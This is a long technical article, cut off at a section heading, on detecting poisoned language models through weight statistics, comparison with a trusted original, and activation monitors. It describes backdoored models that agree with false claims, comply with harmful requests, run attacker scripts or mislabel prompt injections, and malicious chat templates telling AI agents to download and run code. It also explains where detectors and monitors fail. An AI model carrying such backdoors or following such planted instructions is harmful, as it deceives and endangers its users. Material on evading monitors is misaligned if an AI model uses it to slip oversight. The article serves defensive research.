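# Detecting poisoned language models from their weights and activations, and how detection holds up against attackers who know the method

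## How a language model is poisoned, and what an auditor can inspect

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has planted and that stays dormant until a particular cue, called the trigger, appears in the input. The planted behaviour is called the payload. Poisoning a model means planting a backdoor in it by tampering with the training data, the training process or the finished model. The term "backdoor" comes from computer security, where it means a hidden way past a program's checks. A programmer can look for that kind of backdoor in the source code, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of unlabelled numbers that can't be read in the same way. On ordinary inputs, a poisoned model can be indistinguishable from a clean one.

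Besides questioning the model, an auditor who has its files can check its weights for anomalies, subtract the weights of a trusted original from them, try to reconstruct the trigger, or monitor the model's activations as it runs. Each inspection finds some backdoors and misses others, and an adaptive attacker, who knows which inspection to expect, can try to design a backdoor that evades it.

A poisoned model might answer factual questions correctly until a message starts with a particular phrase. When a user writes that the capital of Australia is surely Sydney and asks whether that is right, the model answers that it is Canberra. When the user sends the same message with "Quick check:" in front, the model agrees that it is Sydney. It does the same with any wrong guess on any subject. The trigger is "Quick check:" and the payload is agreement with a false statement. This payload is mild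 but hard to find. Ordinary quiz questions would never expose it, and a tester who came across a single case would probably attribute it to the well-known tendency of chatbots to flatter.

Researchers measure how reliably a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. If a tester sends 200 wrong guesses with the trigger phrase in front and the model agrees with 190 of them, the attack success rate is 95%. The tester also needs to send the same 200 guesses without the phrase. If the model then agrees with only 4, the phrase causes the agreement. Agreement with 180 would mean that the model accepts most wrong guesses with or without the phrase, so the 95% would not indicate a backdoor.

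### What sits on disk and what exists only while the model runs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. "Quick check:" might be three tokens, one for each word and one for the colon. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers (often 4,096). This vector is the starting value of a running total, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Each token position has its own running total. If *h* is the total at one position, a layer in a typical design first adds *a*, the output of a step called attention, giving *h* + *a*. It then adds *m*, the output of a small network called an MLP, giving *h* + *a* + *m*. After the last layer, the model turns *h* at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the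 next token.

Most of this work consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices, which are large grids of numbers. In attention, three matrices turn each position's *h* into a query, a key and a value. The model takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and every earlier one, converts the results into shares that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. The model computes the first word of its reply at the end of the user's message, some twenty tokens after the phrase "Quick check:", so if the reply depends on the phrase, attention must have carried some trace of it forward. The MLP then works on one position at a time. One matrix computes thousands of intermediate values, called neurons, and another turns the active neurons into an addition to *h*. A neuron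 that became active only when that trace was present, and then raised the score of "Yes", could in principle deliver the payload by itself, though ordinary training tends to spread such a job over many neurons.

The matrices are the model's weights, which are stored in a file and stay the same whatever the user types. The running totals, attention shares and neuron values are activations, which the model computes afresh for every input and which are lost unless someone records them. The backdoor is therefore always in the weights, but mixed in with everything else the model has learned. It may be obvious in the activations, but perhaps only when the input contains the trigger, which the auditor doesn't have.

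A model's file holds more than weights, and in a recent case attackers used the other parts. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Their files were in GGUF, a common format for running models on one's own computer. A GGUF file also contains a chat template, a small program that wraps the user's message before the model reads it. In three of the five models, a phrase in the user's message made the template insert a false instruction, which told any AI agent with access to a command line to download and run a script. The other two files contained a Windows trojan after the end of the weights, in a part the loading software does not read, and a template that made the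 model print the command to unpack it. Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but a copy of one file was still available on Ollama, another distribution site.

A template that reacts to a secret phrase is as bad for the user as a backdoor in the weights, but it is a much easier problem for the auditor. The auditor can read the template as text, and can find surplus bytes by comparing the file's length with where the weights should end according to its header. Düzgün's tool removes the template and any surplus bytes without changing the weights, so poisoned weights would stay poisoned. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out more generally that safe file formats and malware scanners deal with code that runs when a model loads and do not examine behaviour encoded in the weights.

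### Fine-tuning and adapters

Developers set the weights by first pretraining the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and then post-training it on smaller and more carefully chosen material so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Anyone with the resulting file can train the model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. If *W* is one of the original matrices and *W′* is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the weight difference is ΔW = *W′* − *W*. An auditor who has both files can compute ΔW exactly. Interpreting it is harder, because if fine-tuning teaches the model medicine and also plants a backdoor, ΔW combines the changes from both.

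Fine-tuning often trains only a small number of parameters. The most popular way to do this is an adapter called LoRA, which leaves *W* as it is and stores the change as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = *BA*. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the two together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The adapter's rank, here 8, limits how many independent directions the change can have. People share adapters as small separate files, load several at once, and merge them into full models by adding *BA* to *W*. A merged file looks like any other, and the auditor can isolate the change only if she has the original weights to subtract. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites earlier work in which backdoored adapters spread as people merged and re-uploaded them, so the publisher of a poisoned model may not know that it is poisoned.

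### Three attackers

How much of this process an attacker controls determines what traces they leave and what the auditor has to compare.

The weakest attacker can only contribute training data, by putting documents where a developer's web crawler will collect them. Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that such an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models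 trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Because a model might learn to produce gibberish more easily than to misbehave in a particular way, Souly and colleagues also tested a switch from English to German and, in fine-tuning, compliance with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. In both cases the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The backdoors were also precise. Near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally, stayed high. In the running example, a precise backdoor would activate on "Quick check:" but not on "Quick chat:".

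A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a more serious payload. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus, then put the models through entirely clean post-training. The resulting agents would download and run an attacker's script on the user's machine. The most effective trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which looks ordinary and could well appear in a victim's own request. With this trigger, the attack success rate after all post-training was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. A rare string of symbols reached only 10.5% in the largest model. All three models were trained on the same corpus, and therefore on the same number of poisoned documents, but the larger ones learned more from them. This fits the finding of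 Souly and colleagues and extends it, since the attack here worked better on larger models.

The 92.7% figure is not comparable with success rates from single attempts, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any one of them produced the payload. A chance of about 8% on a single try would be enough to give that figure. They reasonably argue that a deployed agent meets its trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

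The next attacker downloads an open model, fine-tunes it and uploads the result under an attractive description. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack on coding agents, which read a user's files and execute commands. The attacker chooses the training data, the training method, the trigger and the payload. He can also learn how the common agent programs format their inputs, because anyone who runs them can see it. After publishing the model, he can't control who downloads it or which program they run it in. Across two models, three agent programs and three payloads, the attack success rate reached 96.2%. Some of the poisoned models did better than the clean baseline on standard benchmarks, which gives people a reason to download them. Syros and colleagues add that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.

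Some cases fall between these two attackers. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn of poisoned datasets as well as poisoned models as a route to running commands on a victim's machine: a developer who fine-tunes on somebody else's dataset can poison her own model without meaning to. (Three of the people behind that warning also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so it is not independent evidence.)

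The last attacker edits the weights directly, without any training. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, November 2026) reported that AI agents had planted backdoors in vision-language models, which take images as well as text, by editing as few as 0.0003% of the weights. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) traces this approach to 2020 work on image classifiers. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable language model that acts as an agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons.

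A hand-edited model differs from its original in only a few places. A fine-tuned model may differ in every weight matrix, mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison. If the poison entered during pretraining, the official release is also poisoned, so subtracting its weights from those of a later fine-tune cancels out what the auditor is looking for.

### Why not simply train the backdoor away?

Further safety training may not remove a backdoor. The classic test is *Sleeper Agents* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger, such as the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and then applied standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the misbehaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback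 (training towards answers that people prefer) and even adversarial training (searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour and training against them). In some instances, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more exactly, which made them look safer than they were.

The running example suggests why. Suppose the developer trains the quiz model on another ten thousand wrong guesses, none of which begins with "Quick check:". The model already corrects nearly all of them. Training changes weights in proportion to the model's errors, and here there are almost none, so it is unlikely to change whatever connects the phrase to the word "Yes". If "Quick chat:" also happened to work, adversarial training might find it and would then teach the model to respond only to the true phrase.

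Hu and colleagues have shown that a backdoor can survive later training even if the attacker poisons only the pretraining data, a question *Sleeper Agents* left open. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, the attack success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. However, Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean text gradually weakened their backdoors, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate to check whether further training has removed a backdoor, so she needs another way to detect it.

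Testing a model from the outside is a poor substitute for inspecting its weights and activations. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for their clean model. Trying random triggers is impractical unless the trigger is very short. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, which would take more than thirty years to test at a million per second. The trigger also may not be a phrase. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of about 800 backdoored models, some of which are triggered by a style (Generation Z slang) or by any conversation about a certain person.

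### What the auditor may hold

An auditor's chance of finding a backdoor depends a good deal on what she has besides the suspect model. She may have a reference model, a trusted model that is usually the original the suspect was fine-tuned from. She may have clean fine-tunes, which are models she knows to be harmless that were fine-tuned from the same original. These show what ordinary weight changes (ΔWs) look like. She may have labelled poisoned models, such as those that TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, produced for training and testing detectors. She may have some or all of the training data. She may also know which behaviour she fears, even if she doesn't know what triggers it.

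The table lists what the main inspections usually require. "Helps" means the inspection can run without the item, but having it makes the inspection work better or its verdict easier to interpret.

| Inspection | Suspect's weights | Reference model | Clean fine-tunes | Labelled poisoned models | Training data | Feared behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for statistical oddities in the weights | needed | – | helps | – | – | – |
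| Training a classifier to recognise poisoned weights | needed | – | needed | needed | – | – |
| Comparing the suspect with its original | needed | needed | helps | – | – | – |
| Recovering the trigger by scoring candidates | needed | – | – | – | helps | needed |
| Recovering the trigger from text the model has memorised | needed | – | – | – | – | – |
| Watching activations | needed | – | – | – | helps | helps |

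Researchers disagree about what an auditor can realistically be expected to have. Hughes and colleagues assume only that the auditor has the weights and knows the feared behaviour. They argue that a real auditor can't count on a trusted reference model, a trusted dataset or advance knowledge of the trigger's properties, because an insider may have deleted the poisoned data and the maker of an open model may never have released any. Microsoft went further in one respect when it announced a scanner in February 2026. It assumed no knowledge of the behaviour either, because a practical scanner cannot know what it is looking for. Ruling out a trusted reference model is probably too strict in one very common case. Somebody who uploads a fine-tune to a public site normally says which model it started from, and the auditor can download that model from its original publisher. A model that a company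 trained from scratch has no such starting model, so the stricter assumption is right there.

An auditor may also not know which behaviour to test for. If they suspect our quiz model of agreeing too readily, they can write a test in an afternoon that gives the model two hundred wrong guesses and counts the replies that begin with "Yes". But if they fear only that "something is wrong", they have no specific behaviour to test for, and even a list of twenty feared behaviours may not include the one the model has.

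### How to score a detector

Attack success rate describes the backdoor, so evaluating a detector requires other metrics. Most detectors give each case a suspicion score and leave the user to set the threshold. A case may be a whole model or a single input, and good results on one don't imply good results on the other. A detector that is very good at picking out triggered inputs may be unable to identify a poisoned model that nobody has yet triggered.

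Suppose a detector scores seven models. The three poisoned models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four clean ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the auditor flags every model that scores above 0.5, she catches two of the three poisoned models and wrongly flags one of the four clean ones. The false-positive rate, which is the share of clean models that the detector flags, is then 25%. If she raises the threshold to 0.65, she still catches two poisoned models and the false-positive rate falls to zero. If she lowers the threshold to 0.35, she catches all three, but the false-positive rate is 25% again.

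AUROC summarizes the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned case scores above a randomly chosen clean one. Three poisoned and four clean models make twelve pairs, and the poisoned model scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1.

An AUROC of 0.92 is good for ranking models by suspicion, but it does not measure how many clean models will be flagged at the threshold the auditor uses. When poisoned models are rare, that number matters most. Düzgün found five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories. A weight scanner with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag more than 32,000 clean models in the same collection.

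## Screening weights without running the model

The way to inspect a model that takes the least computation is to calculate a few statistics from its weights and compare them with the same statistics from models known to be clean or poisoned. The auditor never runs the suspect model, so she doesn't need the trigger, test inputs or any knowledge of the payload. For a small adapter, the calculation can take less than a second on an ordinary processor. On a site with millions of repositories, this may be the only inspection that is practical to run on every model.

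*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the average size of the weights did not distinguish poisoned from clean image classifiers in the TrojAI programme. A backdoor might be expected to make the weights larger, since a poisoned model has to react strongly to a few tokens, but the two groups overlapped so heavily that a threshold on average size did no better than chance. A more flexible classifier, given the size of each weight matrix separately, was right 64% of the time, so poisoning had left some trace in the weights that the average did not show.

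Huster and colleagues trained a classifier to detect poisoned models from their weights. They treated each weight as a feature, kept the 1,000 that best separated clean from poisoned training models, and fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the model is poisoned. If all the models came from a common original, they subtracted its weights first. For models that start from random weights, two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so weights at the same position may not correspond. Sorting the weights of each matrix by value removes this dependence on order. On one set of image classifiers, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 1.0.

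Without sorting, the same method scored AUROCs between 0.89 and 1.00 in five of six TrojAI rounds, including 0.97 on question-answering language models. It scored only 0.52 in the sixth, where the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. Every later detector of this kind has also had to deal with test models that differ from its training models.

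### Twenty numbers from an adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce an adapter to 20 numbers computed from its 21st layer. They form ΔW = *BA* for the layer's query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O) attention matrices. The output matrix writes the result of attention back into the residual stream. The 20 numbers are five statistics for each ΔW, most of which depend on its singular values.

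A matrix turns one vector into another, and it usually stretches some directions more than others. The largest singular value, σ₁, is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The next, σ₂, is the greatest factor among vectors at right angles to the vector stretched most, and so on. The adapters in these experiments have rank 16, so each has at most 16 singular values above zero.

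A 2×2 ΔW with rows (4, 3) and (3, 4) stretches the vector (1, 1) to (7, 7) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 7 and 1. Changing one sign, so that the rows are (4, 3) and (−3, 4), gives a matrix that makes every vector five times as long, so both its singular values are 5. The entries have the same sizes in both matrices, so the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is √50 for both. The norm therefore doesn't capture that the first matrix puts most of its effect into one direction while the second spreads it evenly.

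Two of the five statistics measure this difference. The energy concentration is the largest singular value divided by the sum of them all:

*E* = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

It is 7/8 = 0.875 for the first matrix and 5/10 = 0.5 for the second. The spectral entropy uses each singular value's share of the sum, *p*:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

The entropy is 0.38 for shares of 7/8 and 1/8, and 0.69 for two equal shares, the highest possible value for two. The other three statistics are σ₁, the Frobenius norm, and the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are extreme compared with the rest.

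These statistics were chosen because a backdoor often links a simple cue to a simple response. Such a link might need only one or two directions, which would make a poisoned adapter look more like the first matrix, with high concentration and low entropy. Five statistics from each of four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter, which a logistic regression combines into a score between 0 and 1.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained one such detector each for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each detector learned from 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones. The clean adapters had been trained on eight datasets that ranged from coding to film reviews. Half of the poisoned adapters had the trigger "cf" and half had "Important update:", and between 1% and 5% of their training examples were poisoned. Each detector then correctly classified all 100 adapters in a test set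 of 50 new clean ones and 50 new poisoned ones.

The test adapters had the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates as the training adapters, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. They differed from the training adapters in their random seeds. The perfect score therefore shows that the detector can recognise new adapters made in the same way as the ones it was trained on. Even for those, zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 6%.

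It is also hard to say what the detector recognises, because no statistic alone captures a signature of poison common to all three models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored each statistic by itself, averaging over the four matrices. Kurtosis did best for Llama, with an AUROC of 0.98, while concentration did best for Qwen (0.83) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The norm and the largest singular value were weak for all three, at 0.57 to 0.65.

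### Using the whole adapter

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) stacks the complete ΔW of the query and value matrices from every layer, without summarising them first. For the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, this makes a block of 64 grids, each 4,096 by 4,096, or about a billion numbers. A convolutional neural network, a type often used to classify images, learns to sort these blocks into clean and poisoned. To train and test it, Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters covering several base models, tasks and kinds of trigger.

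PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98% and 100% when training and test adapters came from the same setting. This held for triggers based on rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical style, and for seven base models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. With 100 training adapters the detector was right 97% of the time, and with 200 it made no mistakes. An older method that runs each model on a set of learned queries was right 51% of the time on the same instruction-following adapters.

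### The training population has to resemble the threat

All these detectors are trained on examples of poisoned models. An auditor can afford to make a few hundred poisoned adapters herself, but she has to choose the triggers and payloads, and the attacker will have chosen different ones.

Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on one of the four kinds of trigger and tested it on the other three, which gives twelve combinations. In eleven of them the accuracy was between 50% and 64%. Half the test adapters were poisoned, so guessing would get 50%. The AUROCs for the same tests were much better, from 0.66 to 0.99. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.85 but an accuracy of exactly 50%. It tended to rank poisoned adapters above clean ones, but its threshold was wrong for the new trigger. An auditor without examples of the new attack has no obvious way to correct the threshold.

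Variety in the training set helps a good deal. When Sun and colleagues trained on three kinds of trigger, using a method designed to bring out what the attacks have in common, accuracy on the fourth kind rose to 90–95%.

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, repeated this kind of test on PADBench with three detectors. Their own, also called Z-PEFT, computes singular-value statistics much like those above, but separately for each of the parallel attention heads in every layer, which each have their own slice of the matrices. The second was PEFTGuard, with training limited to 24 hours. The third was a version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector that uses only five statistics from one layer. The table gives each detector's AUROC on each kind of trigger after training only on the other three kinds.

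| Trigger absent from training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five statistics, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Rare word | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Biblical style | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The results in the last column are far below 100% accuracy, so a summary that works perfectly on one collection of adapters can be nearly useless on another. This test isn't quite a retest of the 20-number detector, because it pools the attention matrices instead of treating them separately, and PADBench supplies only two of the four. But the five statistics also did badly when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested them on the same trigger, so an unfamiliar attack can't be the whole explanation.

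Z-PEFT looks like the best of the three, and its complete training took half an hour. But when Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on a wider mixture of adapters that left out one attack, which makes the model produce toxic text, it scored only 0.64 on that attack. The accuracies they report also depend on a threshold they set using the true number of poisoned adapters in the test set, which no auditor would know.

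PEFTGuard, when trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, had an AUROC of 0.000 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the rank during training. It scored every poisoned adapter below every clean one, which is much worse than guessing. Z-PEFT also did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.26. The two classes were perfectly separable, and PEFTGuard reached 100% when trained on AdaLoRA adapters, but the difference it had learned from LoRA was reversed in AdaLoRA. These classifiers seem to rely partly on a by-product of how poisoned data interacts with a particular training method. Harmless training can also leave unusual patterns in the weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports weight anomalies in a benign fine-tune used as a control.

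The payload may matter as much as the trigger. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues poisoned their adapters with a conspicuous payload, the word "HACKED". For the Llama adapters, they found the direction that the output matrix's ΔW stretches most and listed the 20 vocabulary tokens closest to it. The list contained no token from the "HACK" family in clean adapters, but in adapters with 5% poison one ranked about fifth on average. At 1% poison the word was usually absent, yet the detector still caught those adapters, so it can't depend on this signal alone. Still, a payload that always produces the same rare word is probably about the easiest kind to detect. The quiz model that says "Yes" to wrong guesses after "Quick check:" produces no such word, and neither the triggers nor the payloads in that training set resemble its own.

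### Does the signal fade in larger models?

Huster and colleagues suspected that larger models would be harder to screen. On their hardest language task, the detector did better on two less complex models, Electra and DistilBERT, than on RoBERTa. This fits an older conjecture that a model with spare capacity can store a trigger without disturbing much else, while storing one in a model without spare capacity causes visible changes. According to Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, TrojAI as a whole also found that weight analysis got worse on large architectures.

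*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports the most detailed measurement. Lelle trained adapters to label messages as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to insert unauthorized instructions into an AI system. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation in the style of an internet standard, and it made a poisoned adapter label any injection as harmless. The detector uses a single number, the standard deviation of the typical entry size in ΔW across the adapter's 196 matrices. A high value means that training changed some matrices much more than others.

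On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, this number perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones, but the lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one. On the 7-billion-parameter version, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the AUROC fell to 0.645. Lelle tried 18 other statistics, and none got above 0.70.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
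| Clean adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.24 to 10.52 | 5.78 to 6.32 |
| Poisoned adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.62 to 11.19 | 5.73 to 6.42 |
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

The cause was noise from the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting values and the order of its training data. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the spread among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of the spread in the larger one, where changing the seed had more effect than poisoning. Weak backdoors can't explain the result, because with 15 poisoned examples the trigger worked 96% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter adapters, yet these adapters averaged the same on this statistic as clean ones. The larger model was also easier to attack, since it needed fewer poisoned examples to learn the backdoor.

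Weight screening can still work on models with 7 billion parameters or more. PEFTGuard was almost perfect on models of 7, 8 and 13 billion, with hundreds of training adapters and the full matrices to learn from. Its adapters also mostly had a much higher rank than Lelle's, which may have made them easier to tell apart. Lelle's evidence is about single summary numbers in one model family, and Lelle allows that the collapse may be peculiar to Qwen 7B. A third test, on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, suggests that factors other than model size also matter. The original statistic scored only 0.56 on this small model, while the average size of the changes perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones.

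The two adapter studies also disagree about which statistics are useful. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that norms were weak indicators and that measures of concentration in a few directions were useful. In Lelle's smaller Qwen model, norms were excellent indicators, while the concentration measures scored between 0.52 and 0.64. Both results can be right because the experiments differ in many ways. Lelle's adapters changed every layer, including the MLPs, where most of the difference appeared, while the others changed only the attention matrices of one layer. Neither study gives much help to an auditor who has to choose a statistic before seeing any poisoned models of the relevant kind.

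Thresholds generalize even less well than statistics. Lelle's threshold for adapters of rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. An adapter's configuration file normally states its rank, so a defender can use a separate threshold for each rank, but each combination of model and rank then needs its own clean adapters. Four are not enough, because if the threshold is the highest value among them, a fifth clean adapter from the same process has a one in five chance of exceeding it.

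### Adding a test of behaviour

Lelle also built a detector that runs the model, and combined it with the weight-based one. The new detector puts each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and records how often the adapter classifies them as harmless. If one phrase has this effect far more often than average, the detector treats the adapter as suspicious. The phrases don't have to include the exact trigger, because a Qwen adapter trained on one RFC citation usually reacted to others. When Lelle removed every phrase that mentioned an RFC, this test missed 5 of the 30 poisoned adapters on the smaller model. All five had relatively few poisoned training examples and unreliable backdoors.

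The combined detector flags an adapter if either the weight statistic or the behaviour test exceeds its threshold. On the smaller model it caught all 30 adapters whichever phrases Lelle used, but the weight statistic alone had already caught all 30. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the weight statistic added nothing to the behaviour test, as Lelle acknowledges. With its threshold unchanged, the behaviour test flagged all six poisoned adapters in a small trial and passed the one clean adapter.

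When both tests work, the weight statistic can pick out suspicious adapters without running them or guessing the trigger, and the behaviour test's phrases can then show what sort of text sets them off. The behaviour test requires the auditor to know which behaviour to look for, and its phrases must resemble the trigger. Lelle tried a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", on the smaller model. Without a similar phrase in the list, the three poisoned adapters scored between 0.019 and 0.031 on the behaviour test, and a clean one scored 0.029. Lelle didn't try this trigger on the larger model, but an adapter poisoned with it there would probably pass both tests.

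## Comparing the suspect with a trusted original

Most of what a fine-tuned model can do comes from its pretraining, so an auditor who inspects the weights on their own is looking for a small change against a very large background. A reference model allows her to subtract the background. If a layer multiplies an activation vector *a* by the matrix *W* in the reference and by *W′* in the suspect, the outputs differ by

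*W′a* − *Wa* = ΔW*a*

Comparing the suspect with a trusted original isolates what fine-tuning changed, whether harmless or not. The auditor can study these differences in the weights, the activations or the probabilities the two models assign to words, but she still has to decide whether they include anything that a harmless fine-tune would not produce.

### A monitor built from the weight difference

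In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compute ΔW for the two matrices in each layer that write into the residual stream, one in attention and one in the MLP. Each singular value σ of ΔW has an input direction *v* and an output direction *u*, and ΔW turns *v* into *u* scaled by σ. The output directions with the largest singular values are therefore those along which fine-tuning most changed what a layer can add to the residual stream.

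Suppose ΔW has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 4). Multiplying it by an input (x, y) gives (3y, 4y), so its only nonzero singular value is 5, with *v* = (0, 1) and *u* = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that y is the activity of a neuron that fires only after the trigger "Quick check:". On most messages the neuron is silent and the change adds nothing. A residual stream of (1, 0) then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with *u*, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When the trigger appears and y is 1, the change adds (3, 4), so the stream becomes (4, 4) and the similarity rises to 0.99.

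The monitor looks for jumps of this kind, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload to use it. It keeps the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from each matrix. Zhong and Raghunathan run ordinary conversations through the suspect and record the lowest and highest similarity that any token reaches with each direction. The monitor then flags a conversation if any token's similarity to any direction falls outside the recorded range.

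False alarms should become rarer as calibration continues. Suppose the monitor has processed *n* − 1 ordinary conversations and another arrives from the same source. For a given direction, each of the *n* conversations is equally likely to have the highest or the lowest value, so the latest one sets a new high or a new low with probability 1/*n* each. With *t* ranges, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. For a 32-layer model, the monitor keeps 2,320 ranges, skipping the last three layers and treating the user's and the assistant's tokens separately. After 45,000 conversations the bound is about 10%. The measured rates were around 1% or less, probably because one odd conversation tends to set many records at once.

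The table gives the results for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The ordinary conversations came from WildChat and UltraChat, two public collections of chatbot dialogues.

| How the attacker trained the model | Trigger | Triggered conversations flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several words together | 100% | 0.38% |
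| LoRA | Any one of several words | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 99% | 0.97% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 56% | 1.04% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 73% | 1.04% |
| Poisoned human feedback | A memorised string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Detection rates for full fine-tuning differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. Zhong and Raghunathan trained three models with the same recipe, each triggered by a different pair of words appearing together. After 400 training steps, the monitor caught 100% of triggered conversations in one model, 69% in another and 17% in the third. An auditor with a single suspect model cannot know which of these rates applies to it.

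For some models, the subtraction was essential. The last row of the table covers five models from a 2024 competition to find backdoors, and the monitor caught at least 99% of triggered conversations in each of them. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from *W′* instead of ΔW, the monitor still caught all the triggered conversations in two of the models but only 45%, 43% and 7% in the others, and it flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations.

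The monitor also depends on what the calibration data contains. If a calibration message began with "Quick check:", as some real messages to chatbots do, the monitor would record the suspect's reaction as normal and would probably raise no alarm the next time. Zhong and Raghunathan suspected this problem in the LoRA model for which the monitor caught 67% of triggered prompts, because its trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". They trained another model with rarer trigger words. The monitor then caught 53% of triggered prompts before the reply began, up from 27%, but only 70% by the end of the reply, up from 67%, so common trigger words explain only part of the failure. As published, the monitor also widens its normal range after each alarm, so it may miss a second use of the same trigger. And because it scores conversations, it can't expose a poisoned model until somebody sends the trigger.

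### Training the reference to imitate the suspect

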